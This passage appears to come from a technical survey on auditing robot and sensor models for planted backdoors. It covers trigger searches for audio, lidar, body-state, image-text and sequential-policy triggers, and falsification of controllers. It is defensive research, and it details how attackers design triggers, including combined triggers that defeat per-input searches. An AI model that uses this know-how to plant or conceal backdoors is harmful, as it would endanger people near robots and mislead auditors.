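After a monitor catches a triggered recording, *SpeechGuard* tries to remove the trigger with a mask over the spectrogram, which keeps the cells where speech is stronger and blanks those where the trigger is stronger. The blanked cells would give an auditor a rough outline of the trigger, although Xin and Lv use the mask only to clean the recording. Training the network that produces the mask requires clean versions of the triggered recordings, which an operator investigating a real incident probably wouldn't have.

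### Lidar scans as sets of points

A lidar sends out laser pulses and records a point wherever one bounces back. A complete sweep is a set of points in no meaningful order, and the number of points changes from one sweep to the next. A search can therefore make three kinds of change:

- It can move a point by adjusting its coordinates, which a gradient handles well.
- It can add points, but has to decide how many before a gradient can place them.
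- It can delete points. To make this gradual, the auditor can give each point a weight between 0 and 1 and let the search reduce some weights to zero, provided that the model can process weighted points.

Many lidar models then break the gradient by sorting the points into cells. Suppose the cells are 20 cm wide. The cell number for a point at distance x is x / 0.2, rounded down, so a point at 3.05 m and one at 3.15 m are both in cell 15. Moving a point between those two positions doesn't change the cell number, so the gradient of the cell number is zero. At 3.20 m the point jumps to cell 16. The model may also read the point's exact position within its cell, in which case the gradient can guide the point's movement inside the cell but doesn't show the effect of crossing into the next one. Object detectors also break the gradient at the end, when they discard overlapping boxes.

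In *Mirage*, Parsons and Li (2026) faced this problem as attackers. They designed their trigger on a substitute model that works on the points directly, then used it against detectors that sort points into cells. The method is less useful to an auditor because a clean substitute contains no backdoor to find. An attacker can use one because the aim is to design a pattern that the victim will learn later.

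A gradient-based search needs a gradient from the suspect model itself. To get one, the auditor can soften the sorting of lidar points into cells during the search, so that a point near a boundary counts partly towards both cells. The auditor then checks each candidate trigger on the unmodified model. An evolutionary search is an alternative that needs no gradient, but it only works well with few unknowns.

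### Searching for a single point

*A Backdoor Attack against 3D Point Cloud Classifiers* (Xiang, Miller and colleagues, 2021) introduced the first backdoor for models that classify sets of points. The trigger is a small cluster of points close to the object, such as a ball that a pedestrian might carry. Later that year, the same group published a way to search for such backdoors in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks Against Point Cloud Classifiers*. They had found that the backdoor depends mainly on the cluster's location, not its shape, so the search adds a single point and only has to find its three coordinates.

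The method resembles Neural Cleanse, with distance from the object in place of patch size. For each class s, it looks for a location c that minimises

Σ [ h(s | X + c) − max h(k | X + c) ] + λ · Σ d(c, X)

Both sums run over clean objects X of class s. X + c is the object with the extra point, h(k | X + c) is the model's raw score for class k, and the maximum is over all classes other than s. The first sum falls as the model moves away from the correct answer. The second adds up the distances from c to the nearest point of each object. Whenever the extra point fools the model on at least 90% of the objects, the program multiplies λ by 1.5 to pull the point closer to the objects, and otherwise divides λ by 1.5.

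The search optimizes for any wrong answer, and the auditor treats the most common one as the suspected target. With 40 classes, this takes 40 searches instead of the 1,560 needed to test every pair. The auditor needs ten clean objects per class but doesn't need a reference model.

Closeness alone is a poor test because of natural triggers, which Xiang and colleagues call intrinsic backdoors. In a clean model, one extra point near an object may turn it into a similar class. They use two signs to tell these cases apart. A natural trigger tends to lie close to objects of the target class as well, and its best location varies from one object to the next. The final score for each class is

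r = w · r_t / r_s

where r_s is the average distance from the point to objects of the original class and r_t is the average distance to objects of the target class. The factor w measures how well the best points for individual objects agree with the shared one. An unusually high r suggests a planted trigger.

The search detected eight of nine backdoored classifiers and flagged none of nine clean ones. It missed the ninth backdoor with a p-value of 0.054, against a threshold of 0.05. Based on the published p-values, closeness alone, without the extra signs, would have detected seven of the nine backdoors and wrongly flagged four of the nine clean models. Because the test included only nine clean models, the full method's true false-positive rate could be as high as about 28%.

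These tests used complete, computer-designed objects, each shown alone and aligned the same way. The search also finds the cluster's location but not its shape, so it doesn't fully reconstruct the trigger. Attackers have since adopted other triggers. *Information Blackhole* (2026) lists rotations of the whole object and subtle changes to its surface curvature, neither of which an added point can imitate. A separate search for rotations would be easy because a rotation has only three angles, but searching for curvature changes would be harder because they involve many points at once.

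Most later defences for these classifiers don't search for the trigger. *CloudFort* (2024) criticises the earlier search for the computation it requires, and instead splits each object into parts and combines the model's answers, since some parts won't contain the trigger. *Stealthy and Robust Backdoor Attack against 3D Point Clouds* (2024) describes other defences that randomly rotate the input to disrupt the trigger, or flag an object if the model still gives it the same label after it has been heavily damaged.

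### Lidar object detectors

Nobody seems to have published a trigger search for lidar object detectors. This gap matters most for robots, which have to find people and obstacles in a whole scene. Parsons and Li expect existing point-cloud defences to work poorly on these detectors, because a classifier gives one answer for a few thousand points, while a detector returns a varying number of boxes for a scene of about 100,000 points. They base this on the design of the defences and did not test any.

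The trigger in their own attack is a dense ball of points, one metre in radius, placed on a pedestrian or cyclist. A backdoored version of the detector PointPillars reported a car instead of the person in 73% of cases and reported nothing nearby in another 26%. For a second model, trained on a ball of randomly placed points, the figures were 42% and 58%. A search whose loss rewarded only false cars would miss more than half of the second model's failures, so an auditor should also count people the detector misses.

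The closest published search is ODSCAN, for detectors that use camera images. For each pair of classes, it looks for a patch that makes the detector mistake one class for the other. Reese and colleagues report its evaluation on 594 models from the TrojAI programme, 290 of them with backdoors. They explain that it is natural to assume the trigger is a patch because an attacker can stick one on a real object, whereas a change of style would have to cover the entire scene.

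ODSCAN failed when a later study, *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026), relaxed its assumptions. Some of the backdoors in that study affected every class at once or filled the scene with false objects, so there was no pair of classes for ODSCAN to find. ODSCAN also assumes a patch of one solid colour, which can't represent a chessboard pattern. When the trigger's size, shape and style were all unknown, it recovered nothing meaningful and classified every model as benign, even with 100 optimisation steps instead of 30. A lidar search would have the same unknowns in three dimensions.

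### Putting the physical world into the loss

A candidate that works as a file may fail when someone plays it in a room or builds it as an object. An auditor can account for this by simulating the sensor. Let S(c, δ, θ) be what the sensor would record in context c if trigger δ were present under physical conditions θ. The search then minimises

L(δ) = average over c and θ of ℓ( S(c, δ, θ) )

where ℓ is the loss for one recording. At each step the program draws a few contexts and conditions at random, computes the gradient for each and moves the trigger in the average direction. Researchers who study adversarial examples call this expectation over transformation.

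For sound, θ includes the room, the positions of the loudspeaker and microphone, the start time and the background noise. A room's echo can be summed up by its impulse response h, which is what the microphone would record after a single sharp click. Every sample of a longer sound sets off its own copy of that echo, so the recorded sound is

y(n) = Σ h(k) · x(n − k)

A second sum of this form describes how the microphone strengthens some frequencies and weakens others. Both sums let the gradient through.

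Experiments give some idea of how much these conditions matter. When Yun and colleagues played their siren through a loudspeaker one metre from a microphone, the backdoored model got 81% to 83% of words wrong, compared with 99.9% for the digital version. The clean model got about 25% wrong. During training, they had varied only the recordings and the siren's position in them, without simulating rooms, so a search for a loud, simple trigger may not need detailed simulation either. In Krčo and colleagues' tests, moderate echo lowered the Dench trigger's success rate from 90.2% to 83.5%. Limiting the sound to telephone frequencies lowered it to 53.2%, although the result varied greatly between training runs.

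Lidar needs a more elaborate simulation. The beams leave the sensor at fixed angles and spread apart, so the number that hit an object falls with the square of its distance. A panel that returns 400 points at 10 m returns about 16 at 50 m. Each beam normally stops at the first solid surface, so an object hides whatever is behind it and shows only its near side. The brightness of a point depends on the material, the angle and the distance. *MOBA* (2025) describes a trigger that relies on a surface's material, so a search that varied only shapes would miss it.

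Parsons and Li simulated part of this. They rotated the trigger to match each object's heading so that it would work from different directions. But they added the trigger's points to the scan without removing the points it would hide, and they started with a filled ball of points, whereas a real lidar would record only the near surface. They present the attack as a simulated demonstration and leave a physical test to future work.

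A full simulation would trace each beam to the first surface it meets. The gradient is lost again, because a beam at the edge of an object either hits it or misses. The auditor could restore the gradient by blurring the edges, or do without it and search over a few properties, such as an object's size, position and reflectivity. The second approach suits the warehouse robot, because any trigger the search finds is an object that someone could build and put in an aisle.

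No published trigger search for audio or lidar appears to average over simulated rooms or scans, so the benefit of doing so is untested. Averaging can also hide a trigger. *STEP* cites an attack called TrojanRoom, in which the trigger is the echo of a particular room. A search that averages over a hundred rooms would give that room only 1% of the weight. The auditor would need a second search, without the simulation, to cover attackers who alter the data after the sensor has recorded it.

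## Triggers in a robot's own body state, alone or combined with sight and language

Proprioception, a robot's measurements of its own body state, is the smallest input to search. Six numbers can describe a robot arm's posture, while a second of sound has 16,000 values and a lidar sweep has about 100,000 points. But the results are hardest to interpret for proprioception, because a robot's posture is supposed to affect what it does next.

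### How body state enters a policy

*How Should Vision-Language-Action Models Use Proprioceptive State?* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulated kitchen robot that reports 16 numbers per time step. Seven give the position and orientation of its gripper, seven give those of its wheeled base, and two describe the gripper's fingers. A humanoid with seven joints in each arm and seven in each hand reports 28. Most policies take only the current time step as input, but the kitchen experiments also included histories of up to 96 steps, or 1,536 numbers.

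A vision-language-action model turns camera images and the written instruction into embeddings and processes them together. Some designs convert the body state to another embedding and place it beside the images and words, while others send it directly to the part of the network that generates actions. In both cases, an auditor can compute a gradient for every reading. A third design rounds each number to one of 256 levels and writes the result into the instruction as text, which takes about 66 tokens. An auditor would then have to search by swapping tokens, as with a language model, and 16 numbers at 256 levels allow about 3 × 10^38 combinations.

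### Starting poses and footfalls as triggers

Guo and colleagues tested their starting-pose trigger on a real arm with five policy models and five tasks. The arm failed in 89.5% to 98.3% of triggered runs. Results in simulation varied more. On a set of long tasks, the trigger had no visible effect on two of the models, which failed 45.7% and 43.2% of the time with it and 51.7% and 53.9% of the time without it.

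They also tried three existing defences. Removing up to 10% of the network's neurons left the attack success rate above 90%. Compressing the camera images to half quality left it at 86% and badly damaged normal performance. Semantic Shield, which steers a model's attention towards meaningful parts of the image, lowered the average attack success rate from 90.0% to 89.7%. The last two defences work on images, which don't contain the trigger. Some defences designed for robots have the same limitation, since Fu and colleagues mask a compact patch of the image and *When Attention Betrays* (2026) reconstructs visual tokens.

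The trigger's effect is easier to see in the robot's actions. Syeda and Elmahallawy (2026) rebuilt the attack in *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* and tested it on recordings of two tasks. The payload appeared in 86% and 74% of triggered samples. An outlier detector set to flag about 10% of clean actions flagged 98% and 96% of the triggered ones.

None of these defences searched for the pose, but another of Guo and colleagues' experiments came close. They proposed using the backdoor as a watermark to show whether someone had trained a model on their data. To check for it, they put the robot into a series of candidate poses and ranked the poses by how closely the model's behaviour matched the payload. The planted pose came first 97.3% of the time. However, the candidates always included the planted pose and the examiners knew the payload, whereas an auditor would have neither advantage.

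Foot contacts make a noisier trigger. In the offline test by Zhang and colleagues, 68 samples produced the payload, but seven of them did not contain the trigger. Six of the seven were near misses, such as bumping into a wall. The 76.25% success rate applies to single planner decisions. A robot makes several decisions while crossing the stones, so the chance of activation during a whole crossing may be higher. The researchers ran complete walks only as demonstrations and did not measure that rate. They argue that defences limited to text and images would miss the trigger, but they did not test any.

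### Searching through postures

Guo and colleagues chose a trigger close to the arm's normal starting pose, because a strange posture would attract attention. An auditor could therefore vary each of the six joints by up to 10 degrees either way, in steps of 2 degrees. That gives

11^6 = 1,771,561 poses

At 100 poses per second, the policy could process all of these poses in under five hours. Testing every combination of 20 levels per joint, across each joint's full range, would take about a week and could miss a trigger between two levels. For the humanoid's 28 joints, 20 levels give about 3 × 10^36 poses, so the auditor would need a gradient or a good guess to find the trigger.

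Running the policy on every pose is easier than judging whether the resulting actions are suspicious. Adding a warble to the warehouse robot's microphone shouldn't change what it does, so any large change is suspicious. But the robot should act differently when its posture changes, since an arm that starts 10 degrees further left has to turn 10 degrees further right to reach the same crate. The score B therefore has to compare the robot's action with a sensible action from that pose. The auditor could get one from conventional motion-planning software, or let the robot attempt the task in a simulator and see whether it succeeds. If each attempt took 30 seconds, testing all 1.77 million poses one after another would take about 20 months, so it would be more practical to rank the poses by the first action and simulate only the most suspicious.

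The search also has to stay within postures that the robot can reach, since an arm can't pass through the table or its own base. The readings must agree with each other too. The kitchen robot describes each orientation with four numbers whose squares add up to 1, so a search that adjusts all 16 readings independently will soon produce values that no posture could cause. The camera may also see the arm, and if the search changes the joint readings but not the image, the two will contradict each other in a way that only an attacker who alters the data could reproduce.

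A simulator solves these problems by placing the robot in each pose, rendering the camera's view and recording consistent readings. But many simulators don't provide a gradient, so an auditor could first use the policy's gradient to search over the readings, then move the result to the nearest reachable pose and test it again.

Contacts are harder to search by gradient, even when a simulator provides gradients. A foot one centimetre above a stone registers no force, and raising the stone by a millimetre doesn't change that reading. The gradient is zero until the two touch, when the reading jumps. The software in Zhang and colleagues' robot adds more thresholds. It flags a contact event only when several conditions hold at once, keeps the flag on for a short time and passes the result to the planner as text.

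Four feet have 16 possible on-off patterns at any moment, so ten time steps allow 16^10, or about a trillion, sequences, though a walking robot can produce only a small fraction of them. Varying the floor would be simpler. An auditor could test every combination of 20 stone heights, 20 spacings and 20 patch lengths in 8,000 simulated walks. The useful range is probably narrower still, because Zhang and colleagues found that a sparse patch may not produce a reliable signal, while a dense or tall one can make the robot fall.

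### Clean policies that depend on their starting pose

A search for body-state triggers will find apparent triggers that work every time in robots nobody has tampered with. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?*, trained a robot to put a pen into a holder on a table 80 cm high. It succeeded in all 30 attempts. With the table at 72 cm or 90 cm, it failed all 30 attempts at each height. The researchers then shifted the robot's height reading to match what it would have been at the original table, and it succeeded every time at both heights. The camera images were therefore enough for the task, and the unfamiliar height reading had caused the failures.

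Starting pose can also switch a robot between two distinct behaviours. Jung and Park (2026), in *Policy-Induced Hand Priors in Humanoid Dual-Arm Manipulation*, trained nine policies to make a simulated humanoid pick up an apple and put it on a plate. They ran each policy 20 times from each of 17 starting poses. From one of these poses, the policies' success rates ranged from 15% to 95%.

In another pose, one policy tended to reach with the right hand even when the apple was on the left. Jung and Park compared this pose with a similar one without this effect and swapped the angles of two right-arm joints between the two poses.

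| Starting pose | Original angles | Two most different joints swapped | Two other joints swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favours the right hand | 7 of 8 | 0 of 4 | 9 of 9 |
| Does not favour it | 0 of 12 | 7 of 7 | 0 of 12 |

The figures count attempts with the right hand. The samples are small and cover one task and one type of robot, but the effect has all the features an auditor would expect of a planted trigger. Changing two of the 28 numbers switches the behaviour on and off, while changing two others has no effect. The behaviour also depends partly on sight, because blanking the right wrist camera cut wrong-handed attempts from 97.1% to 40.5%. For a different pair of poses, the same two-joint swap gave a physically infeasible result, so Jung and Park had to swap four joints.

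Such shortcuts come from the training data. In an earlier version of Jung and Park's dataset, the robot started in one pose when the apple was on the left and in another when it was on the right, while apples in the middle appeared with both poses. The policy could choose which hand to use from the robot's posture without looking for the apple. Pairing eight poses with apples on both sides raised average success across six test poses from 5.8% to 63.3% for a policy without wrist cameras.

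An auditor with the training data can look for an innocent pattern of this kind. An auditor without the data could train the robot further, but if a suspected trigger then disappeared, the auditor still wouldn't know whether it was planted or an innocent shortcut. A shortcut should fade once the robot has seen more poses. In Jung and Park's experiments, adding demonstrations from two nearby poses raised success at one weak pose from 30% to 75%. But Guo and colleagues found that prolonged fine-tuning also weakened their planted trigger.

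The robot's behaviour is a better clue, because a shortcut will often repeat something from the demonstrations, such as reaching with the right hand, whereas steering towards a person would need another explanation. This doesn't help when the attack only makes the robot fail at its task, as Guo and colleagues' does, because an unfamiliar pose can cause the same failure.

Some operators could avoid the problem by leaving body state out of the policy's inputs. With two wide-angle wrist cameras and no body-state input, Zhao, Lu and colleagues' robot succeeded in 30 of 30 attempts at 72 cm and 29 of 30 at 90 cm. Such a policy can't respond to a trigger in the joint readings, but it might still respond to the sight of the robot's arm.

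### Why searching each input separately can fail

An attacker can also require two inputs to match at once. Suppose the warehouse robot's backdoor needs both a half-raised arm and a particular word in the instruction. Let p measure how closely the arm matches the trigger pose, from 0 to 1, and let w do the same for the word. A simple model of the backdoor's response is

R = p × w

With an ordinary instruction, w is 0, so R is 0 in every pose, and so is its gradient with respect to p, which equals w. An auditor could test all 1.77 million poses, including the correct one, and see no response. Searching the instructions with the arm in an ordinary pose would fail for the same reason.

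Now suppose the search changes both inputs and starts with p = w = 0.1. The response is only 0.01, but both gradients are 0.1. If each step adds half the gradient, p and w grow by 50% per step and reach 1 after six steps. With a third input that also starts at 0.1, the response begins at 0.001 and the search takes 21 steps. If two or more of the inputs start at exactly 0, every gradient is zero and the search can't move. Trying every combination quickly becomes a lot of work, since 1,000 poses and 1,000 words make a million pairs, and 1,000 possible objects in view raise the total to a billion.

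Backdoors with combined triggers work on robot policies. Li and colleagues used an object together with the word "magic" to make a real arm carry out the attacker's chosen sequence in 50% of trials. Syeda and Elmahallawy combined body state, an image pattern and a code word in the instruction. On recordings of two tasks, the full combination produced the payload in 71% and 63% of samples, and none of the six partial combinations did. Success fell to between 24% and 50% on a larger model that received the body state as text. Syeda and Elmahallawy have not yet tested a backdoored policy on a physical robot.

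They conclude that a defender who found two of the three parts would always see normal behaviour. Their measurements don't fully support this, because they counted only actions that matched the payload. For a simpler backdoor that needed a pose and a code word, they also measured how close the actions were to normal. The pose alone never produced the payload, but only 24% of the actions stayed close to normal. An auditor looking for any change in behaviour could therefore have noticed one, but might not have been able to link it to the backdoor. A clean policy might also have reacted to that pose, and they did not report how one behaved. The image-only test also used just half of the image pattern, so it doesn't show what the whole pattern would do alone.

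When one part of a combined trigger is present, the rest may be easier to find. With the robot in the correct pose, unrelated words in the same format as the code word activated the simpler backdoor up to 48% of the time, while ordinary phrases with a similar meaning never did.

### Searching image and text together

In *TIJO* (2023), Sur, Sikka and colleagues developed a search for triggers split between an image and text. They studied models that answer questions about pictures. In the backdoored models, a small patch in the picture and an extra word in the question together produced the attacker's answer.

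These models don't read the picture directly. A separate object detector picks out 36 regions and describes each one with a list of features. Searching for a patch in the pixels failed because the detector could ignore the patch or lose it when computing the features, which left almost no gradient. TIJO therefore searches over the features. For a suspected answer y, it minimises

average over pictures x and questions q of ℓ( y, f( q + t, D(x) + v ) )

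Here f is the suspect model, D(x) is the detector's description of the picture, t is the extra text and v is a change added to the features of every region. At each step, the program adjusts v by gradient and uses the HotFlip estimate to choose a better token for t. It repeats the search for every possible answer and keeps the lowest loss. A simple classifier, trained on models known to be clean or backdoored, then decides whether that loss is low enough to suggest a backdoor.

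The scores below measure how well each search separated backdoored models from clean ones. Each score is the probability that the search rates a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

| What the search varied | Trigger in text only | Plain patch in image only | Trigger in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.98 | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| Image features | 0.52 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
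| Both | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.92 |

The joint search did nearly as well as each specialised search did on its own kind of trigger, so an auditor doesn't need to know in advance which inputs matter. The score for two-part triggers fell from 0.92 to 0.72 when the program added v to only one region instead of every region.

Finding a combination of words and feature changes that switched a model's answers was very weak evidence of a backdoor. Clean models had such combinations too, and some had a loss close to zero. When Sur and colleagues judged models by how often the recovered trigger changed the answer, instead of by the loss, the score for two-part triggers was 0.53.

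Nobody appears to have published a joint trigger search for a robot policy. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* presents TIJO as a method for vision-language models. *InverTune* (2025) uses image and text embeddings together to search for triggers in models that match pictures with captions, but it reconstructs the trigger only as an image patch.

Some parts of TIJO should carry over to robots easily, because joint readings usually enter the policy directly and many policies process images within the same network, so a gradient can reach both. The number of possible outputs is a bigger obstacle. OpenVLA, a widely used robot model, rounds each of seven action values to one of 256 levels, which gives about 7 × 10^16 possible actions per time step. An auditor would need a loss that falls as behaviour becomes more abnormal, without specifying the payload, and would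 still have to decide what counts as a low loss. Sur and colleagues had hundreds of labelled models for that purpose. The buyer of a warehouse robot has only one policy, and Jung and Park's results suggest that even clean policies for the same task can react very differently to the same pose.

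## Searching through a robot's behaviour over time

An auditor can search through postures by putting the arm in each pose and recording the policy's first action. This doesn't work when the trigger is a sequence of events, because the robot acts in a closed loop. Suppose the warehouse robot's backdoor responds when a forklift reverses, its beeper stops and a person then crosses from left to right. The auditor can't write the lidar readings in advance, because each scan depends on where the robot has driven by then. The auditor has to run the events in a simulator, where the robot can react to them.

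Testing each candidate trigger requires a rollout. If a simulator needs six seconds to run one minute of warehouse traffic, testing 1,000 one-minute candidates takes 100 minutes. With ten possible events at each of 20 moments, there are 10^20 sequences, and the auditor doesn't know how many moments the trigger lasts.

The payload may also take a long time to do visible damage. A robot that turns down the wrong aisle may not hit anything for 100 seconds, which is 1,000 time steps at ten decisions per second. Learning algorithms usually discount distant rewards, multiplying a reward k steps away by γ^k, where γ is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.995, a loss 1,000 steps later counts for only 0.7% of its undiscounted size, so it has almost no effect on a search that relies on discounted reward.

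### Training an opponent to provoke the backdoor

*PolicyCleanse* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2022) studies games between two simulated robots. In one game, two four-legged "ants" or two humanoids run towards opposite finish lines. A backdoored player competes normally until its opponent performs the trigger, a particular series of movements usually 25 steps long. The backdoored player then fails. Each step of the trigger consists of 8 numbers for an ant and 17 for a humanoid. The backdoored players have a recurrent network, which carries memory from one step to the next, so they can respond to a sequence.

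The search depends on a simple observation. Once the backdoor is active, the player goes on doing badly even if its opponent stands still or moves at random. This is hard to see at the first step but clear from the total reward after about 40 steps. The method therefore trains a probing opponent in two phases:

1. In the performing phase, the opponent moves in front of the suspect player for 40 steps with ants or 10 with humanoids. Its reward at each step is the suspect's reward with the sign reversed.
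2. In the observing phase, the opponent stands still for 50 steps while the program adds up the suspect's reward, again with the sign reversed.

If that total is abnormally high, the opponent earns a bonus of 1,000 points, and otherwise it loses 1,000. For ants, the threshold is

threshold = median + 4 × 1.4826 × MAD

where the median comes from 500 runs against an opponent that does nothing, and MAD is the median distance of those runs from it. The factor 1.4826 makes the unit equal to one standard deviation if the totals follow a bell curve. For humanoids, the test is whether the suspect falls over. A standard learning algorithm then adjusts the opponent to earn more. The suspect's weights stay fixed, and the search never reads them.

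The pause helps distinguish a trigger from good play by the opponent. An opponent can lower the suspect's reward by blocking its path, but that effect should fade once the opponent stops moving.

A search's success depends partly on the random seed, which sets the game's starting conditions. In the hardest cases, only 11.6% of seeds led to a trigger with ants and 36.6% with humanoids. One success is enough, so the search can be repeated with different seeds. If seeds succeed independently, 25 give a 95% chance of finding a trigger in the hardest ant case, and seven are enough in the hardest humanoid case. Guo, Li and colleagues combined seeds and correctly classified all 50 backdoored and 50 clean players of each type. A search of 2,500 training rounds took about six hours, although the first trigger usually appeared in less than half that time.

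The sequences the search found reduced the suspect agent's reward about as much as the planted triggers did. In several games they also looked similar to the planted triggers. For ants, however, the planted trigger lay on the boundary between ordinary movements and the sequences the search found, so the search activated the backdoor without reconstructing its trigger.

### Searching a tree of possible actions

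Training a probing opponent is slow, and the training can get stuck on a sequence that lowers the reward only a little. *Plan2Cleanse*, which Chen and colleagues released in May 2026, replaces the opponent's learning with Monte Carlo tree search, a planning method best known from programs that play Go. The root of the tree is a starting situation, each branch is an action by the opponent, and each branch leads to the situation that follows once the suspect has reacted. The search looks for actions a(1), …, a(T) that maximise the expected value of

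Σ γ^(t−1) · ( −r(t) )

where r(t) is the suspect's reward at step t. The program repeats five steps until it has used up its budget:

1. Follow the tree from the root to a situation at its edge.
2. Choose a new action for the opponent there.
3. Run the simulator for one step and record how much reward the suspect loses.
4. Continue the simulation to the chosen depth to estimate later losses.
5. Update the values of all the actions that led to this point.

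In Go, the second step means choosing from a finite list of moves. A humanoid's action consists of 17 continuous numbers, so the possible actions can't be listed. The program instead divides the space of actions into Voronoi cells, one around each action it has tried. Each cell contains every point closer to its own action than to any other tried action. With a fixed probability, the program picks a new action at random from the whole space. Otherwise, it picks one at random from the cell of the best action so far.

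Suppose an action is a single number between 0 and 1, the program has tried 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, and 0.5 did best. The cell around 0.5 runs from 0.35 to 0.7. If the next try is 0.6 and it does better, the new best cell runs from 0.55 to 0.75. The search becomes finer around actions that did well, and the occasional random pick keeps it from ignoring the rest of the space.

The fifth step uses a rule called max backup:

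Q(s, a) ← −r + γ · max Q(s', a')

Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in situation s, and the maximum is over the actions a' that the program has tried in the next situation, s'. Many tree searches use the average instead, which would hide a rare trigger. If the suspect loses 10 points in one of 50 continuations and none in the others, the average loss is 0.2 but the maximum is 10. However, using the maximum means one lucky result can make a useless branch look valuable.

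The program therefore replays each promising sequence to confirm it. For ants, the replayed sequence must lower the suspect's reward far more than 500 random sequences did, judged by the same four-unit rule as in *PolicyCleanse*. For humanoids, the replayed sequence must make the humanoid fall.

Chen and colleagues also tested a very different policy, a controller that connects phones to the base stations of a wireless network. The trigger is a series of signal measurements from one malicious phone, and the payload cuts off another user. They sorted the backdoored controllers by how often the trigger worked. Each search used 500 seeds and ran up to 1,000 episodes, or rollouts, per seed. The table gives the share of seeds from which the search found at least one valid trigger.

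| Suspect policy | Random search | PolicyCleanse | Plan2Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.586 | 0.595 | 0.946 |
| Humanoid | 0.030 | 0.609 | 0.997 |
| Network controller, nearly always responds | 0.013 | 0.949 | 0.936 |
| Network controller, sometimes responds | 0.020 | 0.484 | 0.906 |
| Network controller, rarely responds | 0.015 | 0.121 | 0.735 |

A backdoor that rarely responds is hard to find because the correct sequence usually looks like a wrong one. If a trigger works on 5% of attempts, an auditor who plays exactly the right sequence 20 times has a 36% chance of seeing nothing. Max backup, which scores a branch by its best result, probably helps here because a single success keeps the branch at the top. The result of 0.735 also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.178.

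The tree search worked almost as well when the ants and humanoids received a reward only at the end of the game, +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. An auditor can therefore use it without a running score, as long as the payload eventually changes the result.

The reported reduction in simulator steps is harder to interpret. Plan2Cleanse needed an average of 46 steps to find a humanoid's trigger, compared with 765 for PolicyCleanse. But 46 steps make up fewer than five sequences of the length searched, which seems too few to guide a search when 1,000 random episodes nearly always fail to find the trigger. The count may leave out part of the simulation.

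Chen and colleagues' measurements support a weaker claim than their conclusion that the recovered triggers closely match the planted ones. For humanoids, the average distance from the planted trigger was 2.51 for recovered sequences and 3.70 for ordinary movements unrelated to the backdoor. For ants, the distances were 1.88 and 2.38. The recovered sequences were therefore closer than ordinary movements, but only by about a third for humanoids and about a fifth for ants.

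They also argue that the search must have found the right regions because its results helped repair the policies. Whenever an opponent's action fell in a region marked as dangerous, the program planned a better reply. This raised the backdoored humanoid's win rate from 34.7% to 53.3%. A clean humanoid without this help won only 47.0% of its games under the same triggers, so at least some of the improvement probably came from the extra planning itself.

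### What random search says about dimension

Random search found an ant's trigger from 59% of seeds but a humanoid's from only 3%. An ant's action has 8 numbers and a humanoid's has 17, so random search may break down as the number of dimensions grows, but these two results alone don't establish that.

The comparison doesn't show this, because the ant searches covered 60 steps and the humanoid searches only 10, so a complete sequence had 480 numbers for an ant and 170 for a humanoid. The tests for success also differed: an ant only had to lose an unusual amount of reward, while a humanoid had to fall. Random search did even worse on the wireless network, where the controller has fewer numbers to choose at each step. Chen and colleagues suggest that ants move in a more constrained way, which makes random movements more likely to activate the backdoor.

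What matters to a random search is the share of all sequences that work. If this share is p, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 episodes is

1 − (1 − p)^1000

Calculated from the table, p is about 1 in 1,100 for ants, 1 in 33,000 for humanoids and 1 in 76,000 for the most responsive network controllers. These figures are rough because they treat all the backdoored policies in a group as equally hard to activate. The targets are still far larger than the narrow basin in the earlier example, which fewer than one random signal in 10^86 would reach. They are also surrounded by sequences that do partial damage, so a guided search is well suited to finding them.

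The ant figure may also include some false successes. The threshold for ants comes from the results of random sequences. If those results followed a bell curve, about 1 in 32,000 would exceed the threshold by chance, which would account for successes from only 3% of seeds. But extreme rewards may well be more common in a contact-heavy game than a bell curve predicts, and then some of the 59% would have nothing to do with the backdoor.

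### Measuring the distance to an accident

Engineers who test control systems have a similar problem even when nobody has planted a trigger. They want to know whether some combination of traffic, wind or sensor error will make a car or an aircraft do something dangerous. One approach, called falsification, is to search for an input that makes the system break a written safety requirement.

The engineer first turns the requirement into a signed distance, usually called its robustness. It is positive while the system meets the requirement, negative once the system breaks it, and close to zero after a near miss. For a robot that must always stay at least half a metre from people, it is

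ρ(u) = min over t of [ d(t) − 0.5 ]

Here u is the input signal, such as a pedestrian's path, and d(t) is the robot's distance in metres from the nearest person at time t. If the smallest distance during the run is 1.7 m, ρ is 1.2. If it is 0.3 m, ρ is −0.2. The search changes u to minimise ρ and stops when ρ falls below zero.

More complicated requirements use the smaller of two values for "and" and the larger for "or". Suppose the robot must drive at no more than 0.3 m/s whenever a person is within 2 m. At every moment, then, either the person is further away or the robot is slow enough:

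ρ(u) = min over t of max[ d(t) − 2, 0.3 − v(t) ]

where v(t) is the robot's speed. This formula mixes metres with metres per second, so the engineer has to choose how to scale them. A poor choice can send the search after whichever quantity happens to have the larger numbers.

To keep the search small, the engineer can describe each signal by a few control points. For example, a pedestrian's 20-second walk along an aisle needs 11 numbers if the engineer sets the position every two seconds and joins the points with straight lines. An optimiser proposes a set of numbers, the simulator runs, and ρ shows whether the robot came closer to an accident. The search needs neither the weights nor the reward. It can also catch the robot that delivers its crates on time by cutting through the pedestrian lane, provided someone has written a requirement about the lane.

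### A backdoor that falsification mostly missed

*BADControl* (Burbano, Sasahara et al., USENIX Security 2026) tests falsification against a backdoor planted in PID and LQR controllers, which have no neural network. A PID controller calculates its correction from the current error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. An LQR controller multiplies the measured state by a fixed set of numbers, chosen to balance accuracy against control effort. Engineers can tune both from operating data, and if that data is poisoned, the resulting controller can respond far too strongly to disturbances at one frequency. In a car, the trigger is an outside event that produces disturbances at this frequency, such as a certain driving manoeuvre by another vehicle or patches on the road.

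With the trigger present, a car using adaptive cruise control crashed every time. In a lane-keeping test, the car steered 62% into the opposing lane. Without the backdoor, the car did not crash or enter the opposing lane. A leading falsification tool for autonomous vehicles found a crash in only one of 30 trials.

One crash is still a useful result, because falsification needs only one counterexample. If every trial had an independent 1 in 30 chance of a crash, an auditor would need 89 trials for a 95% chance of seeing at least one, which is practical in many simulators. But one crash in 30 trials is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 17%, and at 0.1% the auditor would need around 3,000 trials.

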